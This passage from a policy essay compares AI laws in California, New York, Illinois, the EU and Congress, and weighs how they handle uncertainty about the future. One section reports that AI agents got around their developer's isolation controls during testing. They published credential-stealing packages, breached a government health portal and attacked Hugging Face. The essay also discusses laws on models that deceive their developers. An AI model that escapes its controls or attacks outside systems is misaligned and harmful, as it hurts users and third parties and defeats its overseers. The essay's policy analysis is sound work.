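| US support for AI training | Federal policy since July 2025 | The skills will last long enough to repay the training |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The largest models might cause a catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same |
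| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The same |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In Congress since September 2026, not law | The danger justifies stopping now |

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) announced the start of an EU ban covering apps that make fake nude images of real people, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These images harm people regardless of what AI can do in 2035, so legislators had nothing to gain by waiting. Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic action doesn't apply to laws like this, which address harms AI already causes.

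Worker training is a less safe choice than it looks because, like the 200-hour course, it depends on a forecast. The AI Action Plan told federal agencies to make AI skills a core aim of the education and training they fund, and proposed a research centre to study AI's effects on jobs. The centre could help officials notice when a course has stopped being useful. Ball thinks it unwise to go further and design remedies for mass job losses that may never come. A commenter on his blog agreed that remedies shouldn't be adopted yet but wanted people to work them out in advance, because AI layoffs will be hard to tell from an ordinary recession while they are happening.

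SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it allows only 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Legislators can justify these requirements without knowing when AGI will arrive, because even a low probability of catastrophe is enough to make them worthwhile.

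Illinois adds yearly audits by independent experts, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that these audits only check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Under a federal draft that Transformer prefers, auditors would also judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, though the company could still ignore their advice.

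The EU's powers are stronger. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the two governments have guessed differently about which models are dangerous.

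Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends far more on the answers to long-range questions. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. A ban would also cost far more than a reporting duty, so the danger would have to be much more likely to justify it. Supporters must also believe that lawmakers can recognise the precursors and that an American ban would help even if other countries carried on.

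Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that 55% to 77% of American adults, depending on the poll, thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. Polls like these show there may be support for strong measures, but they can't show whether a particular ban would work.

The administration has improvised some drastic controls. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary testing of leading models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that the order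 had become a licensing system and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned a month earlier that a government that neglects ordinary policymaking may later take extraordinary action.

### What the rules did when agents escaped

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded the package registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and in July hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that attacks like those on Hugging Face and the government websites happened during research and testing, before the models were released. Many existing safeguards concern what happens once customers can use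 a product.

The EU already required companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why the duty was uncertain. The law's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and lawyers seem to read "property" as physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

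It was also unclear whether the law covered the models. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, came out on 9 July, during the incident. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face but not about the Ruby attack, and hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach. The Australian government didn't learn of that breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

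California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but LawAI doubts that it covers most such cases. Theft of a model or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another category requires harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can't judge with confidence.

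California's legislators foresaw the right kinds of event. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI might escape control or deceive its makers, and the law covers both. But a loss of control counts under the law only if someone is hurt, and the first serious cases, in 2026, injured nobody. Deception counts even without an injury, but only if the developer judges that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. By attending to a long-range question, California produced a useful list of incidents, but its thresholds are too high or too vague to be sure of catching early warnings.

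Governments have since turned to other legal powers. California's governor ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of a critical safety incident. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. The Commission could not fine anyone under its AI rules until a few weeks after the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

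Better reporting rules might have helped a little. If OpenAI had noticed the Ruby attack in May and been required to report it at once, officials would have known two months before July that its agents could attack outside systems. But SB 53 doesn't let California pass such reports to other developers exposed to the same failure, and the public gets only a yearly summary, so Hugging Face might still not have heard about the attack. SB 53 also gives the state no specific power to demand a technical investigation.

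A rule about testing would have addressed the cause more directly. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI experiments, to keep models from doing harm before they are released. A requirement to isolate agents would not have been enough on its own, since OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and they got around its controls. Outside experts might have found the weakness if they had attacked those controls first, though this is impossible to know. Such a test doesn't require an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a company could have run one in 2025.

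Such rules should also be easier for Narayanan and Kapoor to accept. They object to restricting a company for what a criminal might do with its product. In the Hugging Face case, the company's own agents did the damage during its own test, so no criminal customer was involved. Harm had also already occurred, so a new testing rule would no longer be a precaution against a purely speculative harm.

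### Rules that outlast their assumptions

Ball's strongest reason for caution is that regulation is hard to undo. SB 1047 would have written a training computation threshold into law, and he thinks that threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, has a similar problem because its incident rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rules were meant for the most capable models, but in less than a year they had apparently stopped covering several of them. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) discloses that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

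One remedy is to choose a threshold that goes out of date more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. LawAI similarly proposes that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those in training. Both proposals avoid guessing how much computation a dangerous model needs, but they assume that dangerous models will come from large developers. Macgillivray's $300 example gives reason to doubt that they always will.

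Lawmakers can also plan for revision from the start. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though the legislature still has to pass them. The EU's law goes further by letting the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold itself. LawAI wants California's emergency office to be able to add new kinds of reportable incident without a new law. It would also replace judgements about "catastrophic risk" with observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack. Companies would then have less room to argue about whether the duty to report applied.

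American fuel-economy standards show the promise and the weakness of this method. When Congress created them in 1975, it didn't know whether car makers could meet them. It set targets without prescribing the technology, and the Department of Transportation worked out with the industry what was realistic. Real-world fuel economy almost doubled by 2022. But political pressure affected the standards, which stagnated from 1985 to 2011. For several of those years, Congress barred the department from raising them.

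Revising a law can weaken it as easily as improve it. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The same amendment introduced the nudification ban. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but people whom those systems treat unfairly have to wait longer for protection.

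Review dates and triggers therefore reduce the risk of locking in a mistake but don't eliminate it. They work best when the law specifies an observable event, gives someone the power to respond and sets a deadline for the response. They help little when a measure does most of its harm before the first review. A reporting duty that proves useless for a year wastes some staff time, but a year's ban on AI development could send researchers and investment abroad, and they might not return after the ban is repealed.
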